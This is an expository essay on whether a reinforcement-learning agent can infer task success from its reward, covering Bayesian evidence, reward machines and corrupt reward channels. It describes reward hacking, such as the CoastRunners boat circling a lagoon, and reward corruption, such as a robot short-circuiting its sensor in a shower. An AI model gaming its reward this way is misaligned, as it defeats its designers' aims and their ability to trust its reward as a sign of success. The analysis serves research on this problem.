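# Whether a learning agent can know from its reward alone that a task succeeded

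## Reward, task success and evidence

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time, without being shown the right action. Researchers have trained game-playing programs, walking robots and language models this way.

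At each step, the agent receives an observation of the state of its environment, which is everything outside the agent, and chooses an action. The action changes the state, and the agent then receives a new observation and a reward. The agent chooses according to its policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action given everything the agent has observed and done so far. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, give an example of four signals that an environment might send: "cold" with a reward of 0, "warm" with 1, "hot" with 0.3 and "roasting" with 0. An agent in this environment could learn to keep itself warm without being told that warmth was the goal.

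In a Markov decision process, the standard model, the agent sees the state itself. In a partially observable one, it receives only an observation, which may leave much of the state hidden, as Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan explain in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024). An agent that saw the whole state and knew which states the task-giver wanted could tell without a reward whether it had succeeded. The reward matters as evidence when the agent can't see the whole state or doesn't know which states the task-giver wants.

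Legg and Hutter introduce reward as a practical way to give an agent a goal. A designer could build a goal into the agent, but the agent would then have only that goal. The designer could explain the goal in words, but that requires an agent that understands language, and it does not work even on a dog. So they add a separate channel with "the simplest possible semantics", which carries a single number that is higher when the agent's current situation is better. For convenience, they treat this channel as part of the environment. They concede that it would be more accurate to describe a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. The agent cannot control that system, or it could give itself the maximum reward forever.

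The reward channel is everything between the state of the world and the number that reaches the agent. It may include sensors, a person who judges the work, a program that turns the judgment into a score, and a wire. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) considers the common case in which a designer has the goal and a separate agent does the learning, and allows that the designer may observe more than the agent does. Reward can therefore be useful to the agent as a source of information about things it never observes.

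A numerical reward may not be able to express the task at all. According to the reward hypothesis, every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a number the agent receives. Abel and colleagues point out that this is true only if the task-giver's preferences satisfy five axioms, one of which requires a ranking of every pair of outcomes. If someone finds two outcomes incomparable, no standard reward function can capture their goal, even if the agent's sensors are perfect.

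### Three relations between reward and success

A task succeeds when the outcome the task-giver wanted comes about, whether or not any reward follows. Reward can relate to success in three ways.

A reward can define success. If someone sets a program to score points at pinball, and points are the only aim, then the score always shows how well the program did, even if a faulty table awards extra points, because those points also count as success.

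Reward can accurately indicate that a task succeeded. A chess program, for example, receives a reward of 1 for a win, and a few lines of code check whether the final position is a win. Whether the program has won depends on the board, so a bug in that code could in principle produce the wrong reward. If the code is correct, the reward always matches the result, but an agent that infers a win from the reward is relying on the code being correct.

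The reward can also be a report that is sometimes wrong, which is the usual situation outside games. For example, a warehouse robot packs orders for a task-giver who wants the right item in the box. A scale weighs the box, and the robot receives a reward of 1 if the weight matches the one on file. If the robot packs the wrong item and the weight happens to match, it still receives 1. This observed reward (the number the agent receives) is corrupt because it differs from the true reward (the number the agent would receive if reward always matched what the task-giver wanted).

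Some rewards are not meant to indicate success. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) distinguishes between using reward to define the task and using it as "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn the task efficiently. For example, a designer might give the robot a small reward for reaching the right aisle. That reward is correct even though the robot has not yet packed the order.

Errors can also arise in the design of the reward function, before any sensor is involved. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) observe that designers write a reward function with particular training situations in mind, and that it may lead to unwanted behaviour in new ones. They therefore treat the reward function as evidence about what the designer wants. A robot that has just received a reward must also judge whether what the designer wants has happened, and it can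 be wrong about either the goal or whether it was achieved.

### How strongly a reward supports success

Where the report is fallible, Bayes' rule gives the probability of success once the reward has arrived:

P(success | reward) = P(reward | success) × P(success) ÷ [P(reward | success) × P(success) + P(reward | failure) × P(failure)]

In an invented example, the robot packs the right item half the time, so the prior probability of success is 0.5. The scale triggers a reward for 95% of successes (extra padding occasionally throws off the weight) and 5% of failures. After a reward, the probability of success is 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.025) = 0.95.

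The rule is easier to use with odds. The odds of success after the reward equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, P(reward | success) ÷ P(reward | failure). In the example the ratio is 19, which turns even odds into 19 to 1. The result also depends on the prior, so for a clumsier robot that succeeds one time in ten, the same reward from the same scale would raise the probability of success only to 0.68.

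A designer can raise the ratio by making the reward function stricter. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that a reward function needs to reward the agent only when it is clear that the agent has completed the task, which gives the agent a reason to produce histories that make this clear, where possible. Suppose a stricter scale, with a second sensor, gives a reward for only 40% of successes and 1% of failures. The ratio is now 40, and a reward raises an even prior to about 0.98. However, a missing reward is now weaker evidence of failure, since it lowers the probability of success only to about 0.38, compared with 0.05 with the original scale.

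### The policy changes the evidence

These figures depend on how the robot behaves. At first it goes to the listed shelf and tries to grip the item, and most of its failures are dropped goods and empty boxes, which the scale detects. Later it learns to take anything of roughly the right weight from the nearest shelf. If we keep the success rate at one half for simplicity, but 60% of the failures now also bring a reward, the probability of success given a reward falls to 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.30), or 0.61, and the likelihood ratio falls from 19 to about 1.6.

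Nobody has touched the scale. It responds to any given box exactly as before, but different boxes now reach it. If k stands for a kind of failure (an empty box, say, or a wrong item of the right weight), then

P(reward | failure) = the sum over all k of P(k | failure, policy) × P(reward | k)

The policy determines the first factor and the scale determines the second. A measured error rate for the scale reflects both, so it no longer applies once the agent's behaviour changes. When a person gives the reward, the second factor may change too. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* cites a finding that human-provided rewards tend to depend on the learner's entire policy, not just on the current state.

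Learning makes this more than an occasional problem. The robot was rewarded for 50% of its boxes under the old policy and is rewarded for 77.5% under the new one. If the new policy also packed the right item in only 20% of boxes instead of 50%, the robot would still be rewarded for 67% of them. An algorithm that selects for higher reward would therefore switch to the new policy, even though the probability that a rewarded box contains the right item would fall to 0.28.

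Reward hacking is the failure in which a policy does well by the reward in use but badly by the designer's real aim. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines it relative to a base policy, some ordinary way of behaving that the designer had in mind. A reward function is a reasonable proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs when the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

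Laidlaw and colleagues studied a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help to regulate a larger number of human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. Under the base policy, the autonomous cars drive much as people do, and higher speeds go with shorter commutes. Once reinforcement learning optimises for speed, this correlation breaks down and the true reward falls below that of the base policy. They found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic control and blood glucose regulation, and in training a language model on human feedback. They propose penalising the agent for drifting away from the base policy, which keeps it in the region where the proxy is informative about the true reward. They prove that a suitable penalty guarantees a lower bound on the improvement in true reward.

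Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. They prove that over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random), a proxy is unhackable only if it is a rescaling of the true reward or one of the two reward functions is constant. With any other proxy, some policy has a higher expected proxy total than another but a lower expected true total. The theorem concerns expected totals rather than probabilities of success, so it does not bear directly on Bayes' rule.

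An agent has a record of its own actions, which an outside auditor with a list of rewards may lack. If the robot remembers that it reached for the nearest shelf, and has a good model of what tends to come off that shelf, it can condition on the action directly, and knowing which policy it followed adds nothing. Its inference then depends on that model being right, rather than on knowing the policy.

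### High probability and knowledge

Even at 0.95, the robot may not know that it packed the right item. Philosophers have proposed various conditions that a true belief must meet to count as knowledge. One is sensitivity, which means that the person would not believe the proposition if it were false. Nozick (1988) requires this in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, a text abridged from his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, and adds that the person would believe the proposition if it were true. A belief that meets both conditions "tracks" the truth.

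Suppose an order comes in for a blue mug, and a red mug of the same weight stands beside it on the shelf. The robot, still following its original policy, takes the blue one. It receives the reward from the scale and concludes with probability 0.95 that it has succeeded, which is true. But if it had failed on this order, it would almost certainly have taken the red mug, received the same reward and drawn the same conclusion. Its belief is therefore not sensitive to whether it succeeded. The figure of 0.95 is correct as an average over all the orders that the robot cannot tell apart, but this order is one of the few where it would have received the reward even if it had failed.

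Nozick's conditions have rough counterparts in the likelihood ratio. A low P(reward | failure) resembles the first, sensitivity, and a high P(reward | success) resembles the second. The match is rough because the probabilities average over every way of failing, while sensitivity concerns the failure that would actually have happened. More information could make the match closer. If the robot knew about the red mug, it would lower its probability for this order.

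Most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a requirement on knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*. The main objection applies quite well to the robot. If any failure on an order would have left the box empty, a working scale would have withheld the payment, so the robot's belief that the item is in the box is sensitive. Its belief that it is not looking at an empty box on a jammed scale is not sensitive, because a jammed scale would produce the same payment and the same confidence. A sensitivity theorist seems forced to say that the robot knows the first but not the second, which is odd.

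Many philosophers prefer safety to Nozick's sensitivity condition. A belief is safe if it is true in all nearby situations in which the subject holds it. The robot's belief that it succeeded with the blue mug fails this test too if it could easily have grabbed the red one, so the example does not depend on Nozick's theory being right. Whether or not sensitivity belongs in the definition of knowledge, it is still useful to ask whether a reward would have arrived if the task had failed. Whether the agent's belief is sensitive also depends on how the agent forms it, because Nozick's condition, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* states it, is relative to a method. A robot that believes it succeeded whenever it is rewarded fails the condition in the mug example, but one that also requires the camera to show blue may pass.

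### Agents that represent success and agents that do not

So far reward has served as evidence about whether the agent has got what it is after. This is the evidential reading. On the constitutive reading, reward is itself what the agent is after, so a reward for the red mug is not an error from the agent's point of view. Silver, Singh, Precup and colleagues (2021) come close to the constitutive reading in *Reward is enough*, where they hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward.

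Many learning algorithms do not represent success under either reading. One of the simplest keeps, for each action, a running estimate Q of the average reward, and after the nth payment R for that action it applies the rule

new Q = old Q + (R − old Q) ÷ n

A reward of 1 changes Q by the same amount whether it is given for the red mug or the blue mug. The program doesn't represent mugs, boxes or the task-giver's wishes, so it has no belief about success that a reward could support or distort.

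*Reward is not the optimization target* takes a similar view of deep reinforcement learning, in which the agent is a large neural network. A reward for picking up trash reinforces the computations that recognise trash, seek it out and put it away. The essay argues that reward is usually better understood as having this effect on the network than as expressing how good the outcome was. It also predicts that such agents will not come to value the reward signal itself above all else. This prediction is about what training produces and does not follow from the update rule alone.

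A learning agent can become very good at packing boxes without forming any belief about whether it packed the last box correctly. To infer that from its reward, it needs a model of the task, the reward channel and its own behaviour, so that it can estimate how likely the reward would have been if the task had failed.

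## An agent that sees nothing but its reward

Suppose an agent receives no input except its reward, the reward channel never makes a mistake, and the agent knows which reward each state produces. Whether it can tell from its reward that it has succeeded then depends on which other states produce the same reward and on what it can learn by moving around.

### Five cells in a row

Suppose a corridor has five cells, with the goal in cell 5, at the right-hand end. The agent is equally likely to start in any cell and doesn't know which one it is in. It can step left or right, and a step into a wall leaves it where it is. It receives a reward at the start and after each step. The table shows three possible reward rules.

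| Reward rule | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 (goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the distance to the goal | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 at the goal only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 in two cells | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When the reward is minus the distance to the goal, it is different in every cell, so a reward of −2 means the agent is in cell 3 and a reward of 0 means it is at the goal. This works because the goal is at the end of the corridor. If the goal were in cell 3, a reward of −1 would fit both cell 2 and cell 4, and the agent would have to take a step and see whether the reward rose or fell to tell which cell it had been in.

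If the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, an agent that receives 1 knows it has arrived. A single 0 shows only that it is somewhere else, but a run of zeros can reveal its position. For example, if the agent receives 0 at the start and after each of three steps right, it must have started in cell 1 and now be in cell 4.

When two cells carry a reward of 1, a single 1 is ambiguous. The goal always produces a 1 and one in four of the other cells does, so the likelihood ratio is 4. The odds of being at the goal were 1 to 4 beforehand, so they are now even. The agent can tell which cell it is in by stepping right. From cell 5 it bumps into the wall and receives another 1, and from cell 2 it moves to cell 3 and receives 0. Stepping left wouldn't help, since it leads to a 0 from either cell. If the episode ends at the first 1, the agent can't take another step and the odds stay even.

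Sometimes an agent can't find out from its rewards whether it has reached the goal, whatever moves it makes. For example, suppose a corridor of six cells is bent into a ring, with a reward of 1 in two opposite cells, only one of which is the goal. Any series of moves then brings the same rewards starting from either cell.

The agent can infer success if the task has succeeded in every state compatible with its moves and rewards, even if it doesn't know which of those states it is in.

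The reasoning in these examples is an update of a belief state, meaning the agent's probabilities over the states that the world may be in, given its history. Planning methods for partially observable problems usually compute the belief state from actions and observations and leave the reward out. Izadi and Precup (2005), in *Using Rewards for Belief State Updates in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, argued that this discards useful information about the hidden state. If the reward depends on the action a and the state s′ that it leads to, and is independent of the observation once these are fixed, Bayes' rule gives

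new belief in s′ ∝ P(observation | s′, a) × P(reward | s′, a) × the sum over all s of P(s′ | s, a) × old belief in s

An agent without sensors drops the first factor. In the corridor the second factor is always 1 or 0, so each reward rules out the cells that are inconsistent with it. Izadi and Precup tested their update method on several standard problems and reported that it could speed up planning and improve the solutions. Such an update requires the agent to see its reward while it acts, which not every model assumes.

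### Steering by reward alone

Real tasks have far more than five states, and one number per step may not be enough to act on. Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as Observation*, trained policies that receive only a history of recent rewards and actions. They wanted policies that would still work when a task's appearance changes, for example after someone replaces a robot's camera. A policy that receives no images does not depend on how the task looks.

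They call the set of states ε-reconstructible if some function φ turns every history h of rewards and actions into an estimated state that is never further than ε from the true state s:

‖s − φ(h)‖ ≤ ε

An estimate of this kind can also show whether the agent has succeeded, except near the edge of the goal. If the goal is a disc of radius 10 cm and ε is 2 cm, any estimate within 8 cm of the centre guarantees that the agent is inside.

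Byrd and colleagues then bound how much reward the agent loses by working from the estimate. Let V*(s) be the highest expected total reward available from state s, where a reward k steps away counts for γ^k of its face value and γ is below 1. They assume that V* changes smoothly, so that for some constant L the values of two states differ by at most L times the distance between them. According to their theorem, the best policy that sees only rewards and actions falls short of the best policy that sees the state by at most

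Lε ÷ (1 − γ)

In the proof, an agent treats its estimate as the true state and loses at most Lε per step. The discounted losses add up to at most Lε/(1 − γ). With L = 2, ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 1, and halving the error ε halves the bound.

The smoothness assumption seems too weak for this result. For example, an agent might have to go left from one spot and right from another a centimetre away to collect the same prize. The best available total is the same at both spots, so V* is smooth between them, but an agent that can't tell them apart will choose wrongly half the time. The proof also needs the value of each action to change smoothly. With that stronger assumption, the loss is at most 2Lε ÷ (1 − γ), which is still linear in ε.

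In simulation, policies that saw only rewards and actions reached 95% of the performance of policies that saw the state when moving a point to a target in two dimensions, 66% when balancing a pole on a cart, and 70% when driving a car round a track. For the car, Byrd and colleagues replaced the original sparse reward with exp(−d) × cos(θ), where d is the distance to the next waypoint and θ is the angle between the car's heading and the track. A reward of 0.5 could mean that the car is at the waypoint but pointing 60 degrees off, or pointing the right way from a distance of about 0.7. Only the maximum reward of 1 corresponds to a single distance and angle. The car sometimes left the centre of the track to gain information from the change in reward, then corrected its course.

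This kind of probing takes time. Suppose an agent on a plane can work out from its reward that the goal is 5 metres away. The goal could be anywhere on a circle around the agent. The agent moves 1 metre east, and the distance falls to √20, or about 4.47 metres. By Pythagoras, the goal must be 3 metres east of the starting point and 4 metres either north or south. The agent can find out which by moving 1 metre north, because the distance becomes about 3.61 metres if the goal is to the north and 5.39 metres if it is to the south. Byrd and colleagues note that an agent in two dimensions needs at least two such moves before it can act optimally, whereas an agent that sees its coordinates can do so at once.

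The agent has to probe more when the task has more dimensions. In a one-dimensional version of the point task, the reward-only policy collected 98.7% of the maximum reward. With the same length of reward history, it collected 95.9% in three dimensions, 86.0% in five and 57.2% in six, while a policy that saw the state stayed above 99% throughout. Byrd and colleagues expect the error in the reconstructed state to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions when the history has a fixed length. They give an informal argument for this but no proof, and the six results fit it.

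Changing the colours made almost no difference to how well the policies worked, and the driving policy also worked without retraining in a 3D version of the track and on a simulated robot in scans of real buildings. In another test, on the cart and pole, the agent received images and had to estimate either the full state or just the reward from them, after training on 100,000 samples. The reward, a single number, was much easier to estimate than the five numbers that describe the state. The state-based policy scored 189 with estimated states, no better than random actions at 193. The reward-based policy scored 736 with estimated rewards, compared with 836 when it received the real ones.

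These results show that rewards can carry enough information to act on, but not that an agent could rely on rewards alone from the beginning. During training, Byrd and colleagues also pushed each policy towards the actions of an expert that could see the state. This helped a little on the two simpler tasks and a great deal on the driving task, where leaving the track ends the episode. In the scanned buildings, the reward was computed outside the policy from the robot's position relative to recorded waypoints, so it gave the policy some information about where the robot was.

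The method also needs a reward that varies throughout the environment. Byrd and colleagues consider learning infeasible in practice if the reward arrives only at the goal, because the agent then gets no guidance for most of the way. In the corridor, a goal-only reward was still good evidence that the agent had arrived, so a reward can confirm success without helping the agent achieve it.

### When the agent has to learn the reward rule

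An agent that doesn't know the reward rule can't interpret a reward of 1 this way. The reward might depend on the cell, the last move or something the agent did ten steps ago. To find out which, the agent needs other information about what was happening when the reward arrived.

A reward machine is a finite-state machine for representing rules that depend on the past. It is always in one of a fixed number of states, moves between them when certain events occur, and produces a reward with each transition. Suppose the task is to fetch coffee and take it to an office without hitting an obstacle. The machine starts in a "no coffee" state and moves to "has coffee" when the agent reaches the coffee. From there, reaching the office produces a reward of 1, and hitting an obstacle leads to a failure state, after which no reward is possible. The same office cell can therefore produce 1 or 0 depending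 on where the agent has been, so the agent's location determines the reward only in combination with the machine's state.

If the channel is sound and the agent knows the reward machine, it can infer from a reward of 1 that the whole sequence took place. In *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022) studied an agent that doesn't know the reward machine and isn't sure what each cell contains. Its sensors may be wrong about propositions such as "there is coffee here".

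The agent keeps a probability for each proposition in each cell, updates it by Bayes' rule as sensor readings arrive, and treats a proposition as true if its probability is at least 0.5. After each episode, it compares the rewards it received with those its current machine would have produced from the same sequence of events. If they differ, it stores the episode as a counterexample and looks for the smallest machine that fits all the stored episodes. If its beliefs about the cells have changed enough, it discards the machine and the stored episodes and starts again with the new beliefs.

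The agent uses rewards to infer the machine and sensors to infer what is in a cell. It never uses rewards to correct its beliefs about a cell, although Bayes' rule would allow this.

Verginis and colleagues tested the algorithm in 75 house floor plans, where the task was to visit a bedroom or an office and then the kitchen. The algorithm found a suitable machine in all 75, while a version that started with random beliefs and never updated them found one in 63. The researchers left out the other 12 because the search took unreasonably long. With belief updates, the agent had learned the task in half of the runs after 44,400 steps, compared with 189,900 without them. On a harder task with rooms to avoid, the version without updates never found a machine.

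In a separate office simulation, Verginis and colleagues compared a perfect sensor with one that was always wrong. With either sensor, half the runs had learned the task after 776,000 steps, because the agent knew that the second sensor was always wrong and could reverse every reading. The agent needs a sensor whose readings have different probabilities depending on whether a condition is true, and it needs to know the correct probabilities. The simulated readings always followed the error rates that the agent assumed, and Verginis and colleagues leave mistaken error rates to future work.

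The paper proves that the algorithm eventually learns an optimal policy if the agent's beliefs about the cells become correct and the episodes are long enough. The required length grows exponentially with the number of cells. For the office of 108 cells, it exceeds 10³² steps, but episodes in the experiments had at most 2,000. The experiments succeeded even though the guarantee doesn't cover them.

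Finding the smallest machine also takes a lot of computation. Deciding whether a machine of a given size fits the stored episodes is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. In practice, machines with more than 7 states took unreasonably long to infer. The researchers can limit the size in advance, but to do so they need to know roughly how complicated the task is.

A single wrong belief can also make it impossible for the agent to find a machine that fits its records. In an example with ten cells, the agent wrongly believes that an empty cell near the office contains an obstacle. It can go from the coffee to the office through that cell, or by a route of the same length through a real obstacle. On both routes it records coffee, an empty cell, an obstacle and the office, but it receives a reward of 1 on the first and 0 on the second. No machine can produce different rewards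 from identical records. If the agent trusted its rewards, it could take this contradiction as evidence that one of its beliefs about the cells was wrong. If the reward might also be corrupt, the agent wouldn't know whether to doubt the reward or its beliefs. Other mistakes are harmless. For example, if the task accepts either coffee or water, an agent that mistakes one for the other can still find a machine that fits.

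More recent work keeps the uncertainty instead of rounding each proposition to true or false. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes a sensor that detects coffee 99% of the time when it is there and gives a false alarm 1% of the time when it is not. Only 2 of the 108 cells contain coffee, so when the sensor detects some, the probability that it is there is only about 0.65. The agent therefore assigns that probability to the "has coffee" state and the remaining 0.35 to the "no coffee" state, and carries both forward.

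With this method, the agent learned machines from noisy sensors and performed about as well as agents with machines written by hand. It outperformed agents that used a recurrent neural network to remember the past. However, Parac and colleagues assume that the agent, although uncertain about which events led to success, always knows when an episode has ended and whether it reached the goal. They consider this reasonable when a supervisor, such as a person, can accurately judge whether the task is complete. The agent uses this knowledge to check its machine. A low predicted probability of completion counts as a large error if the episode reached the goal, and the agent learns a new machine when the average error becomes too high.

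### A task that no memoryless reward can express

Unlike a reward machine, a standard reward function has no memory. It depends only on the current state and action, and sometimes on the next state. Researchers call such a reward Markov. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* proves that some tasks can't be expressed this way, even if the designer knows the environment perfectly. One example is "always move in the same direction" in a grid where the state is the agent's position. No Markov reward function makes the four policies that do this better than all the others.

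A smaller example from the same work shows why. There are two states and two actions, and the task is to choose each action in exactly one of the states. Suppose the states are rooms A and B, which the agent visits in turn, and the actions are pressing button 1 or button 2. The agent succeeds if it presses different buttons in the two rooms. Let the rewards in room A be a for button 1 and b for button 2, and let those in room B be c and d. The totals for one visit to each room are:

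| Button in room A | Button in room B | Task | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | succeeds | a + d |
| 2 | 1 | succeeds | b + c |
| 1 | 1 | fails | a + c |
| 2 | 2 | fails | b + d |

The two successful totals add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two failing ones, so no choice of rewards can give each success a higher total than either failure. Discounting doesn't change this, because it only multiplies the rewards in room B by a constant.

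The theorem covers finite environments and policies that don't choose actions at random. The researchers also generated tasks at random in small environments. In nearly every setting they tried, some of these tasks were inexpressible, so the problem is not limited to a few contrived tasks. They also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function if one exists and reports when none does. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

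For an agent in the two rooms, a high total reward is not reliable evidence of success, because at least one way of failing earns as much as one way of succeeding. But if a, b, c and d are all different, an agent that knows the rule can tell from the two separate rewards which buttons it pressed. It could then work out whether it had succeeded, if someone had told it the task by some means other than reward. The theorem therefore limits what an agent can learn about its task by maximising reward, but not what it can learn about the state of the world by observing reward.

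A reward machine solves the problem by storing which button the agent pressed in room A. It gives no reward there. In room B, it gives a reward of 1 if the agent presses the other button and 0 if it presses the same one. An agent that knows this rule can conclude from a reward of 1 that it has succeeded.

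## A house robot that receives full reward in the shower

In the corridor, the reward was always correct, and the only difficulty was that several cells could produce the same number. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that always knows its state but may receive the wrong reward there. One example is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The sensor then produces the maximum reward of 1, whatever the robot has done for its owner. The robot knows its reward and knows that it is in the shower, but it can't tell from this whether its owner wants it there.

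The same thing can happen without a broken sensor. OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a video game in which boats race and players score by hitting targets along the route. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored on average 20% more than human players. The game counted the points correctly, but the reward was corrupt for anyone who wanted the boat to finish the race.

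### True reward and observed reward

Everitt and colleagues represent both examples as a corrupt reward Markov decision process. This is an ordinary Markov decision process with a finite number of states, in which two functions together determine the reward. The true reward function R gives each state s a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1. The corruption function C turns the true reward into the observed one, in a way that may differ from state to state:

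observed reward in s = C_s(R(s))

In states where the reward channel works, C_s leaves the reward unchanged. In the shower, C_s(r) = 1 for every true reward r. In the boat race, R might depend on the boat's final position, and C would raise the reward in the lagoon. The model also covers an agent that hijacks its own reward channel, since hijacking can be represented as moving into a state where the observed reward is wrong.

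The agent sees the state and the observed reward, but never the true reward. It doesn't know R or C either, only a class of worlds it might be in. Regret measures how much less true reward the agent collects than the best policy for the world it is in. Worst-case regret is the largest regret over all worlds in the class.

### Why averaging doesn't help

If the sensor's errors were random, the robot could reduce them by averaging its rewards over many visits to each room. *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Romoff, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea. The mean of N independent rewards from the same situation has only 1/N of the variance of a single reward, so an agent that learns from estimated averages learns more steadily. In the shower, however, a thousand visits produce a thousand rewards of 1, so the average is also 1 and the robot cannot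 detect the fault from this data.

An agent can even correct random errors that don't average out to zero, if it knows how often they occur. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, consider a channel that turns a true reward of 1 into 0 with probability e₊, and a true reward of 0 into 1 with probability e₋, at the same rates in every state. The agent replaces each observed reward with a surrogate:

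- after an observed 1: (1 − e₋) ÷ (1 − e₊ − e₋)
- after an observed 0: −e₋ ÷ (1 − e₊ − e₋)

With e₊ = 0.1 and e₋ = 0.2, the surrogates are about 1.14 and −0.29. If the true reward is 1, their average is 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1. If the true reward is 0, their average is 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0. The surrogates have a higher variance, so the agent needs more data.

The correction fails when the two error rates add up to 1, because an observed reward of 1 is then equally likely whether the true reward is 1 or 0. The rates add up to 1 in the shower, where e₊ is 0 and e₋ is 1. When the agent doesn't know the error rates, Wang and colleagues estimate them by inferring the likely true reward from repeated observations, but in the shower every observation would support the wrong answer.

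Their method worked well on the noise it was designed for. It raised a standard algorithm's average score on five Atari games by 84.6% with an error rate of 10%, and by 80.8% with an error rate of 30%. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) uses a later noise model that allows random errors to change which policy looks best. Those errors still depend on the true reward, whereas the shower's fault depends on the room and occurs every time.

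### Every world has a twin

Suppose the robot can choose between two rooms and observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.2 in the kitchen. At least two worlds fit these observations.

| | Shower | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 1 | 0.2 |
| True reward in world A (no corruption) | 1 | 0.2 |
| True reward in world B (reversed rewards) | 0 | 0.8 |

In world B, the channel turns every true reward r into 1 − r, so 0 becomes 1 and 0.8 becomes 0.2. The robot should be in the shower in world A and in the kitchen in world B. Every possible series of visits produces the same observed rewards in both worlds, so the likelihood ratio between them is always 1 and the robot's odds on world A never change.

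Let p be the fraction of its time that the robot spends in the shower. In world A it collects an average reward of p + 0.2(1 − p), which is 0.8(1 − p) less than the most it could have collected. In world B it collects 0.8(1 − p), which is 0.8p less than the most it could have collected. These two shortfalls, or regrets, add up to 0.8 for any p. The robot therefore minimizes its worst-case regret by splitting its time equally, which gives a regret of 0.4 in each world, half of the largest possible regret.

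Everitt and colleagues prove that something similar holds in general. They assume that the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, so that 1 − r is a possible reward whenever r is, and that the class contains every true reward function and every corruption function. Take any world with functions R and C. Its twin has the same rooms and the same ways of moving between them, with a true reward function R′ and a corruption function C′ defined by

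R′(s) = 1 − R(s)

C′_s(x) = C_s(1 − x)

The observed reward in the twin world is C′_s(R′(s)) = C_s(1 − (1 − R(s))) = C_s(R(s)), the same as in the original world. An agent following any given policy therefore sees the same histories with the same probabilities in both worlds and acts the same way.

Let G be the true reward that a policy can expect to collect over t steps in the original world. At every step the true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1, so the same policy can expect t − G in the twin. Let M be the highest total that any policy can achieve in the original world and m the lowest. The highest total in the twin is then t − m, which goes to the policy that does worst in the original. The policy's regrets are

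- in the original world: M − G
- in the twin: (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of M − m. M − m is the largest regret that any policy could have in the original world. So if we start from the world where M − m is greatest, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the maximum. This result is called a no-free-lunch theorem, after similar theorems about optimisation.

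With more rooms, the robot's average regret can be greater than half. Suppose there are ten rooms and the robot can go straight to any of them. Whatever rewards it observes, it spends at most a tenth of its time in at least one of the rooms. The class contains a world with the same observed rewards in which that room has a true reward of 1 and the other nine have 0. The robot's average regret in that world is at least 0.9. It would have done just as well by wandering between the rooms at random.

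Everitt and colleagues don't find their theorem surprising, because if every corruption function is possible, there is effectively no connection between observed and true reward. The theorem concerns the worst case, so a robot can still bet that it is in world A if it believes reversed sensors are rare, but that belief has to come from something other than its rewards. Researchers who infer a reward function from human demonstrations or comparisons face a related problem, which *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) calls partial identifiability, in which several reward functions are equally plausible given the data.

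### An agent that treats reward only as evidence

Everitt and colleagues get further by assuming that the corruption is limited. Some states may be safe, such as the laboratory where the designers built the robot and checked its sensor. At most q of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. The researchers considered assuming instead that the observed reward is always close to the true reward, but the shower and lagoon examples violate that assumption.

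Limiting the number of corrupt rooms rules out some worlds. If at most one of the two rooms is corrupt, the robot can't be in world B, where both are. But it could be in a world where only the shower is corrupt and the true rewards are 0 in the shower and 0.2 in the kitchen, so it still doesn't know which room is better.

The paper then assumes an easy environment. The agent can reach every state from every other and can stay in any state it chooses. High true rewards are also common. For any δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half of them have a true reward of 0.5 or more. The paper acknowledges that agents outside toy problems usually can't stay in any state they choose, but a failure is more striking under such favourable conditions.

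The paper compares two agents under these assumptions. One maximises observed reward, so it goes to the shower and stays there. The other treats observed reward as evidence about the true reward. It starts with a probability for each world in the class, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it observes rewards, and maximises expected true reward. Because it is not designed to seek high observed reward for its own sake, one might expect it to avoid the shower.

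It can do just as badly. For any number n ≥ 2 of risky states, Everitt and colleagues construct a class of worlds where both agents have a long-run worst-case regret of 1 − 1/n per step, which is 0.9 with ten risky states. The class meets all the assumptions, and each world in it has at most two corrupt states.

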